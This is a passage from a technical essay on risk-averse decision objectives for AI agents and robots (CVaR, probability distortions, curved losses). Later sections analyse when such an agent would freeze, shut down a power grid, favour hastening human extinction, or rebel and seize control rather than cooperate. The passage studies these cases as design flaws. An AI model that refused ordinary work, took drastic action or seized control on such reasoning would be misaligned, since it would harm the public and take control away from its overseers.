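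An ordinary CVaR limit of 100,000 at α = 0.05 permits an action with a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000 if the action otherwise gains at least 125,000. An expected tail loss limit of 100,000 forbids it whatever the gain, because the largest loss it permits at a 1% chance is 500,000. But this limit still counts losses linearly, so it would permit a one-in-a-million chance of losing five billion. A shortfall limit that squares the losses and also permits a loss of 500,000 at 1% would permit a loss of only 50 million at one in a million.

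Limits of this sort need a separate objective. An agent that only minimised expected tail loss would do nothing, because gains would give it no reason to act.

How much gains should count also depends on who receives them. If a company's agent endangers a town to raise profits, the townspeople have good reason to want a test that leaves the profits out. If the agent is deciding whether to approve a vaccine, the people at risk from side effects are also the people it would protect from the disease, and a rule that ignored the benefit would serve them badly. Koch-Medina, Munari and Šikić accept a similar point about finance, noting that their model leaves out any benefit that a profitable institution brings to its creditors or to society.

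### Distorting probabilities or curving losses

For pure losses, a power distortion ranks gambles in exactly the same way as a curved count of the losses. Suppose a gamble loses N with probability p and otherwise nothing happens. With g(p) = p^r, its weighted loss is p^r × N. Raising this to the power 1/r does not change the ranking of any two gambles, and gives

(p^r × N)^(1/r) = p × N^(1/r),

which is the expected value of N^(1/r). With r = ½, the agent ranks pure losses as an agent that minimises the expected square of the loss would.

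The Dutch rule can therefore be read in two ways. It requires p × N² to be at most 0.001, which looks like a limit on squared deaths, but this is equivalent to requiring √p × N to be at most 0.032. A derivation in TU Delft's textbook fits the second reading better. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a national limit on the expected number of deaths a year plus three standard deviations, both of which are linear in deaths. Suppose 1,000 independent sites each have a yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. The standard deviation of the yearly total is about √(1,000p) × N, and for rare accidents the expected number is small relative to this. If the national limit is 3, then √(1,000p) × N must be at most 1, so p must be at most 0.001/N², which is the Dutch line for industrial sites. The steep slope comes from the square root in the standard deviation, without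 assuming that a death counts for more in a large accident.

The rule Farmer proposed for nuclear power stations in 1967 has the same ambiguity. Momal writes it as p^0.66 × x, where x is the size of the release, and argues that it goes beyond expected utility because the value of the risk is not proportional to its probability. But if the exponent is two thirds, the rule ranks single accidents as the expected value of x^1.5 does. Both also treat the same certain loss c as equally bad as the gamble, since c^1.5 = p × x^1.5 gives c = p^(2/3) × x. Choices between single accidents therefore cannot show which theory a regulator holds.

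Momal also asked colleagues at IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute, what number one must divide an accident's probability by to cut its risk by a factor of 2, 3, 5 or 10. Of 37 people, 11 answered with the same factor they were given, which implies risk neutrality. Among the others, the implied exponent on probability averaged between 0.55 and 0.6 for a severe accident with controlled releases, and below 0.4 for an accident on the scale of Fukushima. A pure distortion applies a function g to the probability alone, so it cannot produce an exponent that depends on the size of the accident. The evidence against it is weak, however, because respondents found the questions very hard and many seemed to apply a formula such as squaring the number.

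The two approaches can rank gambles differently once a gamble has more than one possible loss. Let gamble A have a 1% chance of losing 200 and a 1% chance of losing 100, and let gamble B have a 1% chance of losing 230. Under the square-root distortion, A has a weighted loss of 24.1 and B has one of 23, so the agent prefers B. The expected squared losses are 500 for A and 529 for B, so an agent that squares losses prefers A.

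The difference is much larger when the gamble includes a gain. Suppose a gamble loses L with probability 0.01 and otherwise gains G. An agent with the square-root distortion accepts it if G/L exceeds 0.111. An agent that squares losses and counts gains in full accepts it if 0.99G exceeds 0.01L², so G/L must exceed 0.0101 × L.

| Loss L | G/L needed, square-root distortion | G/L needed, squared losses |
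|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.111 | 10,101 |

The agents nearly agree when L is 10, but the squaring agent requires a gain of about ten billion before it will accept a 1% chance of losing a million. Two rules that look identical to a regulator of hazardous sites, who sees only deaths, would therefore produce very different behavior in an agent that also pursues benefits.

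### Curving first and distorting afterwards

The most natural reply to these objections is rank-dependent utility, which applies a curved utility function to the outcomes and then distorts the probabilities. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, in which the distortion captures the agent's attitude to risk and the utility function its attitude to wealth. Rank-dependent utility answers the objection about linear counting, and also the one about gains if the utility of gains has an upper limit. But if the utility function now makes the agent treat catastrophes differently, the distortion needs another justification.

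Take the curved cost used earlier, in which a loss of L counts as L + L²/1,000 and gains count in full. The agent accepts the two-outcome gamble if

G/L > g(p)/(1−g(p)) × (1 + L/1,000).

Only the last factor depends on the size of the loss, and only the first depends on the probability. For a 1% risk, the square-root distortion makes the required ratio 11 times higher than it would be without distortion, and for a one-in-a-million risk about 1,000 times higher, whether L is ten or ten million. CVaR at α = 0.05 makes the ratio about 20 times higher for every rare loss, so a designer could get almost the same choices about rare catastrophes by dropping the distortion and multiplying every loss by 20.

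In *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility*, Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2015) found a similar division for small risks. They take one of an agent's possible outcomes, add an even chance of gaining or losing an amount ε, and work out what the agent would give up in that outcome to avoid the extra risk. This premium is closely approximated by the sum of a term proportional to ε, which comes from the distortion, and a term proportional to ε², which comes from the curve.

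Suppose the distortion function g is the square root, the extra risk affects cases between 0.9% and 1.1% from the worst, and the agent has constant absolute risk aversion of one per million. For a stake of 1,000, the distortion adds 25 to the premium and the utility curve adds 0.5. At 50,000, each adds 1,250. At 200,000, the distortion adds 5,000 and the curve adds 20,000. Relative to the curve, the distortion therefore matters most for small stakes, where a designer worried about catastrophes needs it least.

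Actuaries have proposed a rule that behaves this way. Tsanakas and Desli (2003), in *Risk measures and theories of choice*, thought neither distortion measures nor the exponential utility behind the entropic measure was satisfactory alone, so they combined them. Their measure behaves roughly like a coherent one for small portfolios and takes on the properties of the exponential one for large portfolios. In the earlier example of an action that kills L people with probability 0.01 and otherwise saves 0.3L, the entropic agent with a = 0.001 accepted if L was below about 4,300. Adding CVaR weights at α = 0.05 lowers that limit to about 276. If the action saved only 0.24L, the combined agent would refuse even at L = 10, whereas the entropic agent would accept. Raising a would also lower the limit to 276, so only the caution about small losses depends on the distortion.

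An agent with the square-root distortion also values a cut in risk most when it eliminates the risk entirely. The agent would pay 0.001 of the catastrophe's cost to eliminate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but only 0.000005 of the cost to reduce a 1.0001% chance to 1%. Both reductions prevent the same expected harm, yet the agent would pay 200 times as much for the first. An agent that curves its losses but does not distort probabilities would pay roughly the same for both. It is hard to see why an agent averse to catastrophe should have this preference, unless the distortion represents something other than its own attitude to risk, such as doubt about the probabilities. Tsanakas and Christofides (2006) mention that the distortion may instead reflect what regulators demand rather than what the individual prefers.

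Distorting probabilities also rules out additive consistency, even when the outcomes are curved. An agent is additively consistent if adding the same independent risk to two options never changes which one it prefers. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* includes a theorem that the only additively consistent rank-dependent utilities are the plain mean and the entropic measures, none of which distorts probabilities.

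An unrelated risk can change whether a CVaR agent accepts a gamble. Suppose the agent values gambles by their average over the worst 5% of cases (α = 0.05), and is offered a 1% chance of losing 100 and otherwise a gain of 20. The average over the worst 5% is (4 × 20 − 100)/5 = −4, so the agent refuses. If it also faces an independent 5% chance of losing 1,000 whatever it does, the worst 5% of cases are those in which it loses the 1,000. Within those cases the gamble adds its ordinary average of 18.8, so the agent accepts. The background risk makes the agent risk-neutral about every independent gamble too small to change which cases are the worst 5%.

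Majumdar and Pavone warned that adjusting a cost function to make a robot more cautious "can quickly turn into an exercise in 'cost function hacking'". The squared-loss rule above shows how this could happen. It compares a gain of G with L² in whatever units the designer uses, so converting from dollars to cents makes the agent a hundred times stricter unless someone adjusts the formula. A designer who keeps changing a cost function until the robot behaves well in tests has little idea what it will do in other situations.

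But the same is true of a designer who keeps changing α. Majumdar and Pavone's designer has also already had to assign a cost to every outcome, and so decide how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than a lamp post. Leaving outcomes linear is itself a judgement about how much size matters. Majumdar and Pavone's warning is a better argument for stating the curve openly, in fixed units and before testing, than for doing without one.

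### Infinite tail averages

Some losses have no finite average. Suppose the probability that a disaster kills more than x people is 1/x, for every x from 1 upwards. The VaR at the 5% level is then 20 deaths, but the average of the worst 5% is infinite, because the probability of larger losses falls too slowly. If the probability is instead 1/x^k, CVaR is finite only when k is above 1. The power distortion p^r gives a finite value only when k is above 1/r. For the square root, that means k above 2, the same condition as for the expected squared loss. Under exponential utility, the expected loss of utility is infinite for every k. Objectives that respond more strongly to large losses tend to be infinite for more distributions.

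An agent that assigns minus infinity to several options cannot choose between them. Halving the chance of disaster leaves the average at minus infinity, so the agent fails the responsiveness test in a new way. Herdegen and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting their theorems to gambles with a finite average.

A disaster can't kill more people than are alive, so real death tolls have an upper limit. Cutting off the 1/x distribution at eight billion deaths gives a CVaR of about −416 at α = 0.05, and cutting it off at eight million gives about −278. Under the square-root distortion, the values are about −179,000 and −5,700. The limit makes the objective finite under both measures, but with the square root the value depends mainly on the limit the designer chooses.

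The economist Martin Weitzman described a related difficulty for expected utility in his 2009 "dismal theorem", which he applied to climate change. Suppose utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of such a collapse has a heavy tail. The amount of present consumption worth giving up for one more certain unit in the future is then infinite. Weitzman's remedy was to set a floor on how bad the future could be, but the result depends heavily on the floor. A distortion objective applied to consumption would give a finite answer without a floor, because losses cannot exceed total consumption and the objective counts losing all of it as only ten times as bad as losing a tenth.

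## Extreme pessimism: refusal, inaction and drastic intervention

Designers can make a CVaR agent more cautious by lowering α, so that it judges each action by a smaller fraction of its worst outcomes. Suppose an action has a probability p = 1/10,000 of losing L and otherwise gains G. The agent accepts it only if G/L exceeds p/(α−p).

| α | Weight on the loss | G/L needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
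| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.111 |
| 0.0002 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.00011 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | no gain is enough |

Cutting α from 0.05 to 0.0002 raises the required ratio from 0.002 to 1. As α falls further to 0.0001, the ratio grows without limit, because the worst 1 in 10,000 cases are all catastrophes and the gain has no weight.

### A cliff for losses of every size

The required ratio of gain to loss also rises sharply as the chance of loss approaches a fixed α. At α = 0.001, the agent requires a gain equal to the loss when the chance of loss is 0.0005, 9 times the loss at 0.0009, and 99 times the loss at 0.00099. At 0.001 it refuses every offer. Close to α, a 10% error in the estimated chance of loss can therefore change the required gain elevenfold.

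The limited compensation test requires a cliff of this kind, since above some chance of catastrophe no prize should be enough. But CVaR puts the cliff at the same probability for every loss, however small. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for each parcel, except that 1% of parcels arrive late and lose it 1. At α = 0.001 the worst cases are all late parcels, so the robot scores the job at −1 and refuses it. It would accept the job if it scored a day of a hundred independent deliveries together, because even on a very bad day nearly all the parcels arrive on time. Pooling does not help when the loss is a catastrophe, because a hundred good deliveries cannot make up for it.

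Lowering α also stops the agent from being useful in the sense defined earlier, where an ordinary task worth 10 carries a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,000,000. If the designer sets α to one in a million so that the agent refuses every prize once the chance of catastrophe reaches that level, the agent requires about 1,000 to do the ordinary task and therefore refuses it. The agent does the task only if α is above about 1 in 10,000, and at that setting it will accept a 1-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe in exchange for a gain equal to the loss.

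### Robots that freeze

Roboticists call a version of this the freezing robot problem. In a dense crowd, every path has some chance of collision, so a planner restricted to safe paths finds none and the robot stops.

*RCSP* (2026), a paper on steering robots among moving obstacles, explains how planning for the worst case can make a robot too cautious. The planner simulates many possible futures for each command, then scores the command by its average progress minus a penalty for the most dangerous future. One extreme or noisy simulation can therefore rule out a good command. The robot may brake, hesitate, make long detours or never finish its route, even though most of the simulated futures are safe. The paper's own method instead bases the penalty on the average over the most dangerous fraction α of futures.

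With few simulations, the two penalties are the same. A planner that simulates 100 futures at α = 0.01 averages over just one of them. An accident with a 1-in-10,000 chance appears in about 1% of such batches. The planner applies the full penalty in those batches and plans as though the accident could not happen in the rest.

Raising α above its worst-case level doesn't always allow the robot to move either. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, study robots that must keep a safety margin at every step, and use CVaR to measure how small that margin might become. If α is low and fixed, a robot close to several moving people may have no movement that meets the limit. Their controller therefore starts with α near zero and raises it only until some movement becomes possible, up to a set maximum. They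 acknowledge that there may be no solution even at the maximum.

A CVaR limit is also stricter than its level suggests. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, uses the formula μ − cσ for a normally distributed margin, where c is φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α and φ is the normal density. At α = 0.1, c is about 1.75, so a robot that just meets the limit breaches its margin in about 4% of cases rather than 10%. This fits the simulations in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025). Limits on VaR and CVaR at the 10% level both kept the robot safe there, but the VaR version reached its target more often and never ran out of time.

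Under this formula, the robot grows more cautious gradually as α falls. Lowering α from 0.05 to one in a million raises c only from 2.06 to 4.95, so the robot leaves a wider gap but still moves. An abrupt switch to inaction occurs when a single bad outcome has a fixed probability that the agent cannot reduce by being a little more careful. A robot can usually reduce the risk by keeping a greater distance from a pedestrian, but an agent deciding whether to release a new pathogen-killing virus may have no such option.

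### When doing nothing is dangerous

Extreme pessimism leads to inaction only if inaction carries little risk. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, a car that must never crash can stay safely in the garage. But a car that has stalled in the fast lane of a motorway is in danger, and pessimism gives its controller no reason to leave it there.

Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000,000, α is 0.01, and doing nothing carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. If every other option also has a chance of 1% or more, all the options have the same CVaR. A CVaR limit would then leave the agent with no permitted action, and a CVaR objective would give it no reason to prefer one action to another. Under the worst-case measure, any two plans with some chance of the same catastrophe tie, even if the chances are one in a billion and one in two.

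Once the outcomes differ in severity, the agent is no longer indifferent and can choose badly. It would accept a certain loss of 999,999 to avoid a 2% chance of losing 1,000,000.

Reducing the risk is worth nothing to this agent until the chance of catastrophe falls below α. Cutting it from 2% to 1.1% is worth nothing, but cutting it from 1% to 0.9% is worth 100,000, a hundred times as much as to an agent that maximises expected payoff. The agent therefore has a reason to skip modest precautions and look for something that removes the danger altogether. For example, if it runs a region's power supply, it might have to choose between doing nothing, spending 1,000 on precautions, and shutting down the grid for months at a guaranteed cost of 900,000.

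| Plan | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff | CVaR, α=0.01 | Square-root distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2% | −20,000 | −1,000,000 | −141,400 |
| Precautions | 1.1% | −12,000 | −1,001,000 | −105,900 |
| Shut down the grid | 0% | −900,000 | −900,000 | −900,000 |

The CVaR agent shuts down the grid and ranks the precautions last. The agent with the square-root distortion takes the precautions, as a risk-neutral agent would, so the CVaR agent's mistake comes from the flat part of its distortion function. But the square-root agent has the same underlying tendency, since it would pay up to 141,400 to eliminate a 2% chance of catastrophe, seven times the expected loss. Any concave distortion function g has g(p) at least equal to p, so every agent with such an objective will pay at least the expected loss to remove a risk completely, and usually more. The same decision weight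 that stops an agent from creating a danger makes it spend heavily to remove an existing one.

A designer might try to prevent drastic interventions while keeping the agent cautious by scoring each action relative to doing nothing. Doing nothing then scores 0, however dangerous it is, and the agent never shuts down the grid. But it also turns down sensible precautions. Suppose that spending 1 would remove the 2% risk entirely. Relative to doing nothing, the agent loses 1 in 98% of cases and gains 999,999 in the rest. The CVaR agent considers only the worst 1% of cases, and it loses 1 in all of them, so it refuses the precaution and leaves the risk in place.

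### An argument for hastening extinction

The most drastic intervention derived from risk aversion is ending the human race. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) addresses longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities are ensuring that humanity has a long future and that it goes well. They usually argue from expected value. Pettigrew keeps their view of what is good but replaces expected utility with Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which distorts probabilities as described earlier.

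He imagines a donor who can keep her money, give it to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life, and a long future contains ten billion people for a billion years. A donation to either charity changes the chance of extinction in the next century by 1 in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures adjust in proportion.

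| Future | Value | Probability now | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 0.00001 | 0.00000003 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 0.0000001 | 0.00000015 |

An expected-value maximiser gives to the Happy Future Fund, which adds about a billion units of expected value. The last column gives the weights for a moderately cautious donor, with g(p) = 1 − (1−p)^1.5. She values an even chance of 100 units or nothing at about 35 units. For her, the long happy future contributes about 0.3 trillion units, the middling one 0.1 trillion and the miserable one −1.5 trillion. Since the total is negative and extinction is worth close to zero, she does best by giving to the Quiet End Foundation.

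Most of the reversal comes from how little weight she gives the long happy future. That weight is about 1/300 of the future's probability, while her weight on the miserable future is only 1.5 times its probability. A CVaR agent gives the long happy future no weight at any α up to 0.99999, because it lies outside the tail. On Pettigrew's numbers, even a barely cautious CVaR agent would therefore hasten extinction.

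Pettigrew also argues that people who are not risk-averse themselves should reach the same verdict. In his example, the leader of a roped group of eight mountaineers must decide, without consulting the others, whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because someone who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most populations contain many cautious people, and he expects future ones to as well. If so, a donor whose choice affects future people should be cautious on their behalf.

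With g as above, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead whatever the initial chance of extinction. Multiplying every value by the same factor, to allow for animals or artificial minds, also changes nothing. But the ranking reverses if the long happy future is more than about 2.5 times as valuable as Pettigrew assumes, for example because of its art and science. If the exponent is 1.6 instead of 1.5, even a future eight times as valuable does not reverse the ranking. The ranking can also change if both charities spend some of the money on making the surviving futures better. Pettigrew does not tell anyone to hasten extinction. He expects many readers to reject the longtermist's values instead, and says he does not know what to conclude.

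Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) that the mountaineer should turn back for the simpler reason that people should not impose a serious risk of harm on others without their consent. This also explains why it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without asking how they feel about risk.

They then show that deferring to future people's attitudes can make every choice wrong. Suppose a woman can have a child in her twenties who will be either very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious, or a different child in her thirties who will certainly be satisfied and will grow up bold. The cautious child's attitude to risk favours having the later child, and the bold child's attitude favours having the earlier one, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies she should have had the other. Mogensen (2022),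 in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, raises the related difficulty that no known way of combining different people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and works when choices affect who will exist.

These replies count against the claim that everyone should be cautious on behalf of future people, but they don't help with an agent that already has a distortion objective. For such an agent, the more important objection is that extinction is a poor way to prevent misery. For any given cut in the chance of a long miserable future, moving that probability to a middling or happy future is better than moving it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also point out that realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war or runaway climate change, would make a miserable future more likely.

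This is a good answer for a human donor, but it depends on which options are available. An agent with a distortion objective will prefer preventing tyranny to ending humanity if both cut the chance of misery by the same amount. If ending humanity cuts that chance by much more, the agent may still choose to end humanity. The point about violent means also relies on the limits of human power, which a much more capable agent might not share. A designer would therefore be relying on the agent's circumstances rather than its objective to keep it from reaching Pettigrew's conclusion.

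Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case in which a cautious agent chooses immediate human extinction even though waiting might let it prevent another risky civilisation. All civilisations turn out the same way, with a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance of utopia, worth +100 each. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it also prevent a civilisation on another planet. With g(p) = 1 − (1−p)², one civilisation is worth −2 and an empty planet is worth 0, so the agent prefers both planets empty. Yet ending humanity now, which leaves the other civilisation to develop, scores −2, while waiting scores −15.5. The chance of emptying both planets adds a middling outcome, which lowers the weight on utopia by more than it lowers the weight on dystopia. A CVaR agent makes the same choice at α = 0.5. It prefers to wait if α lies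 between 0.15 and 0.45, where it gives utopia less weight to begin with. At 0.15 or below it is indifferent, because its worst cases are all dystopias either way.

### Seizing control to prevent a catastrophe

One worry is that an agent averse to catastrophe would try to take over, since it may have a better chance of removing a danger if nobody can interfere. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the research organisation Forethought to train AIs with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), answers this worry with a worked example. The AI's score p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and its utility is u(p) = 1 − exp(−0.01p). Each dollar it receives buys one more blue paperclip or prevents a red one. There is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, which would create 2,000 red paperclips.

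If the AI rebels, it has a 50% chance of succeeding, which would bring a vast number of blue paperclips and prevent the catastrophe. If it cooperates, it expects a 51% chance of being paid $394, which would not prevent the catastrophe but would make up for part of it.

| Outcome | Score | Rebel | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no payment | −2,000 | 10% | 9.8% |
| Catastrophe, payment | −1,606 | 0% | 10.2% |
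| No catastrophe, no payment | 0 | 40% | 39.2% |
| No catastrophe, payment | 394 | 0% | 40.8% |
| Successful takeover | very large | 50% | 0% |

The AI cooperates even though this doubles the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. Its utility falls so steeply as the score drops that a score of −2,000 is about 50 times as bad as −1,606, so the payment removes about 98% of the harm when it arrives. In practice, the AI minimises the chance of a catastrophe with no payment. That chance is slightly lower if it cooperates, so it chooses likely mitigation over less likely prevention.

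This reasoning does not carry over to a CVaR agent. At α = 0.05, the agent is indifferent because both options have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe without payment, so both score −2,000. Neither the payment nor the prize for takeover makes any difference. At α = 0.1 it cooperates, because cooperation scores −1,992 and rebellion −2,000. At α = 0.2 it rebels, because rebellion scores −1,000 and cooperation −1,799. It strictly prefers to cooperate only if α is between 0.098 and about 0.1005.

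This is because CVaR counts losses in proportion to their size. To a CARA agent, 394 dollars is nearly as good as preventing the catastrophe, but to a CVaR agent it offsets only a fifth of the loss. At α = 0.2, the CVaR agent needs a payment of about 1,961 to cooperate, nearly the full loss from the catastrophe. If the catastrophe were a loss of 2 million red paperclips, the CVaR agent would need about 1.96 million, while 394 would still satisfy the CARA agent. An agent using the square-root distortion also rebels in the original example, even if the only benefit of takeover is ending the danger.

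A low α doesn't make a capable agent safe either. Suppose the AI thinks a takeover has a 99% chance of succeeding and cooperating has a 99.9% chance of bringing a payment of 500. The CARA agent cooperates. The CVaR agent at α = 0.05 rebels, although payment is more likely than a successful takeover. It scores cooperating at about −1,500 and rebelling at −80 or higher, even if takeover has no other benefit.

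Forethought's reply depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that money can partly make up for the catastrophe. If the AI thinks the catastrophe is all or nothing, so that only control would help, it compares a 10% chance with a 20% chance and rebels. The second is that payment is more likely than a successful takeover, which Forethought does not expect to be true for extremely powerful AIs.

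Forethought also considers when an AI would obey an instruction that raises the risk of catastrophe. If the AI would receive its payment for obeying in 90% of catastrophes, only one in ten goes unmitigated, so it will obey even if this makes catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. If the chance of payment is 50%, it will accept at most a doubling of the risk. But an instruction might multiply a very low initial risk by 1,000, and the AI would then obey only if it was more than 99.9% sure of payment. An AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to cause human extinction to prevent something worse, much as Pettigrew's donor would. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation and prefers AIs whose main aim is to follow instructions within limits.

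CVaR is more moderate than exponential (CARA) utility when a catastrophe is very unlikely. The CARA agent in the example would refuse a gamble that almost certainly yields blue paperclips, however many, if it carried a 1-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. The CVaR agent at α = 0.05 multiplies that chance by 20 and would accept the gamble for a gain of 0.0004. Extreme pessimism about remote risks is therefore a greater danger with exponential utility, or with CVaR at a very small α, than with CVaR at the usual levels.

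### Mixing in the mean

The simplest repair for the cliff is the mixture of CVaR and the mean that broke ties earlier. If the mean has weight ε and CVaR the rest, the distortion function is

g(p) = εp + (1−ε) min(p/α, 1).

This g never becomes flat, so the agent responds to every change in the chance of catastrophe. With ε = 0.1 and p = α = 0.05, the loss has a weight of 0.005 + 0.9 = 0.905. The agent accepts if G/L exceeds 0.905/0.095, or about 9.5, whereas a pure CVaR agent would refuse however large the gain.

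The agent now accepts any probability of catastrophe below 1 if the gain is large enough. It accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe for a gain of just over 10 times the loss, and an even chance for a gain of more than 19 times the loss. It therefore fails the limited compensation test, on which pure CVaR did well. Requiring a gain of 19 times the loss gives little protection when the agent's potential gains are large.

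Lowering ε raises the gain the agent requires to accept a risk, but makes it proportionally less responsive to changes in the probability of catastrophe. When that probability is just above α, the gain must be roughly 1/ε times the loss, yet the agent will give up only ε times as much as a risk-neutral agent to make the catastrophe less likely. At ε = 0.001, it would need a gain of about 1,050 times the loss to accept a 5% risk. But it would give up only 10 to cut the chance of losing 1,000,000 from 10% to 9%, while a risk-neutral agent would give up as much as 10,000.

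The mixture does little to prevent drastic intervention. In the power grid example, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, doing nothing scores −902,000, the precautions −902,100 and the shutdown −900,000. The agent still shuts down the grid and ranks the precautions last, because they cost 1,000 and the cut in risk adds only 900 to the score. On Pettigrew's numbers, an agent using a mixture with ε = 0.1 hastens extinction at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.1.

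In the takeover example, giving the mean some weight makes matters worse. At α = 0.05, the pure CVaR agent is indifferent between rebelling and cooperating because the two options differ only outside the tail. With any weight on the mean, the agent rebels if a successful takeover brings more than two blue paperclips.

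## Wrong probabilities and unforeseen outcomes

The gambles discussed so far had known probabilities. A real agent has to estimate them, and its estimates are likely to be worst for catastrophes, which are rare or have never happened. Armstrong and Brigo's study of share options already gave a sign of this difficulty, because its results changed with the model of share prices. One defence of distortion objectives is that extra weight on bad outcomes also protects an agent that has underestimated their probability. This protection has a limit, which one can calculate.

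### A margin for error

The defence relies on the fact that a coherent measure equals the worst expected value over some set of probability distributions. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) describes this set for CVaR. It contains every distribution an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities in the agent's model without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. The adversary hurts the agent most by moving as much probability as possible onto the worst outcomes. The worst fraction α of cases then has a total probability of 1, so the expected payoff is the CVaR.

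This guarantees the agent a true expected payoff of at least the CVaR it calculated, provided the true probabilities are ones that the adversary could have chosen. Suppose α = 0.01, and a gamble loses 1,000,000 with an estimated probability of one in a million and otherwise gains 150. The loss has a weight of 1 in 10,000, so the CVaR is about 150 − 100 = 50 and the agent accepts. If the true chance of loss is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate, the expected payoff is still about 50. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the agent has accepted a gamble that loses about 850 on average.

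For any concave g, the adversary can raise the probability of an event from p to at most g(p). The table shows the highest true probability that each objective accounts for.

| Estimated chance | CVaR, α=0.05 | CVaR, α=0.01 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | certainty | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
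| 1 in a billion | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the estimated probability of a loss is a hundred times too low, CVaR gives the loss a hundredth of the weight it would have had with the right probability, while the square root gives it a tenth. CVaR also multiplies any absolute error in a probability below α by 1/α, so at α = 0.01, overestimating a chance of loss by 0.001 adds 0.1 to its weight.

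However, the square root's wide margin for very rare events can make the agent refuse ordinary tasks. For the ordinary task worth 10 with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,000,000, the weighted loss under the square root is about 32, so the agent refuses the task and fails the usefulness test. Under CVaR at α = 0.01, the weighted loss is only 0.1.

Any margin that offsets errors in the agent's probabilities no longer makes it cautious. In the example with a true chance of 1 in 10,000, the agent accepts the same gambles as a risk-neutral agent that knows the right probability. A designer who wants the agent to give catastrophes 20 times their risk-neutral weight, even when it underestimates their probability a hundredfold, has to multiply the two factors and set α to 1/2,000.

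Small errors can also build up over a long task. Chow and colleagues proved that the CVaR of the total payoff equals the worst expected total when the adversary may multiply the probabilities at every step by factors whose product along any path is at most 1/α. Suppose a disaster requires 100 slips in a row, and each slip is 1.05 times as likely as the agent's model implies. The disaster is then about 131 times as likely as the agent thinks, which exceeds the factor of 100 that α = 0.01 covers.

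### Outcomes missing from the model

Distortion risk measures give no weight to an outcome that the model assigns probability zero, because every distortion function has g(0) = 0. This is true even of the worst-case measure. If a robot's simulator has no fires, the robot will not plan for a fire, however small α is.

An additive margin for error can cover missing outcomes. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, consider an agent that knows only a substitute for the true distribution, such as the output of a cheap simulator. Suppose the probability of a payoff at or below any given level differs between the two distributions by at most ε. For payoffs, their bound is

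CVaR_α(true) ≥ (ε/α) × w + (1 − ε/α) × CVaR_{α−ε}(substitute),

where w is the worst payoff possible under either distribution. The first term allows for the possibility that a probability of ε belongs on the worst outcome and the substitute has put it elsewhere.

The bound is often too weak to be useful. Suppose the substitute shows a certain gain of 10, the worst possible loss is 1,000,000 and α is 0.05. If ε is 0.001, the bound on the true CVaR is −19,990. Once ε reaches α, the bound is the worst payoff. An agent can reduce ε by sampling from the true distribution, but by the paper's formula, reaching ε = 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million samples, and cutting the bound's first term to a loss of 100 takes about 60 billion.

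In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*, Coache and Jaimungal (2025) let the adversary change the outcomes themselves. It can choose any distribution within a distance ε of the agent's model, measured by the root mean square difference between their quantiles. With ε = 1,000, it can add a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 to a model in which the payoff is always 0.

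But this change alone may not affect what the agent does. For CVaR, the worst distribution within distance ε lowers any action's score by exactly ε/√α, so using the same ε for every action leaves their ranking unchanged. For the square-root distortion, the reduction is infinite, so all actions tie. Coache and Jaimungal also study a version in which the adversary must preserve the mean and variance, and they describe such constraints as essential for decision problems. A designer could instead set a larger ε for unfamiliar actions, but would then have to judge how unfamiliar each one is.

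### Choosing among many plans

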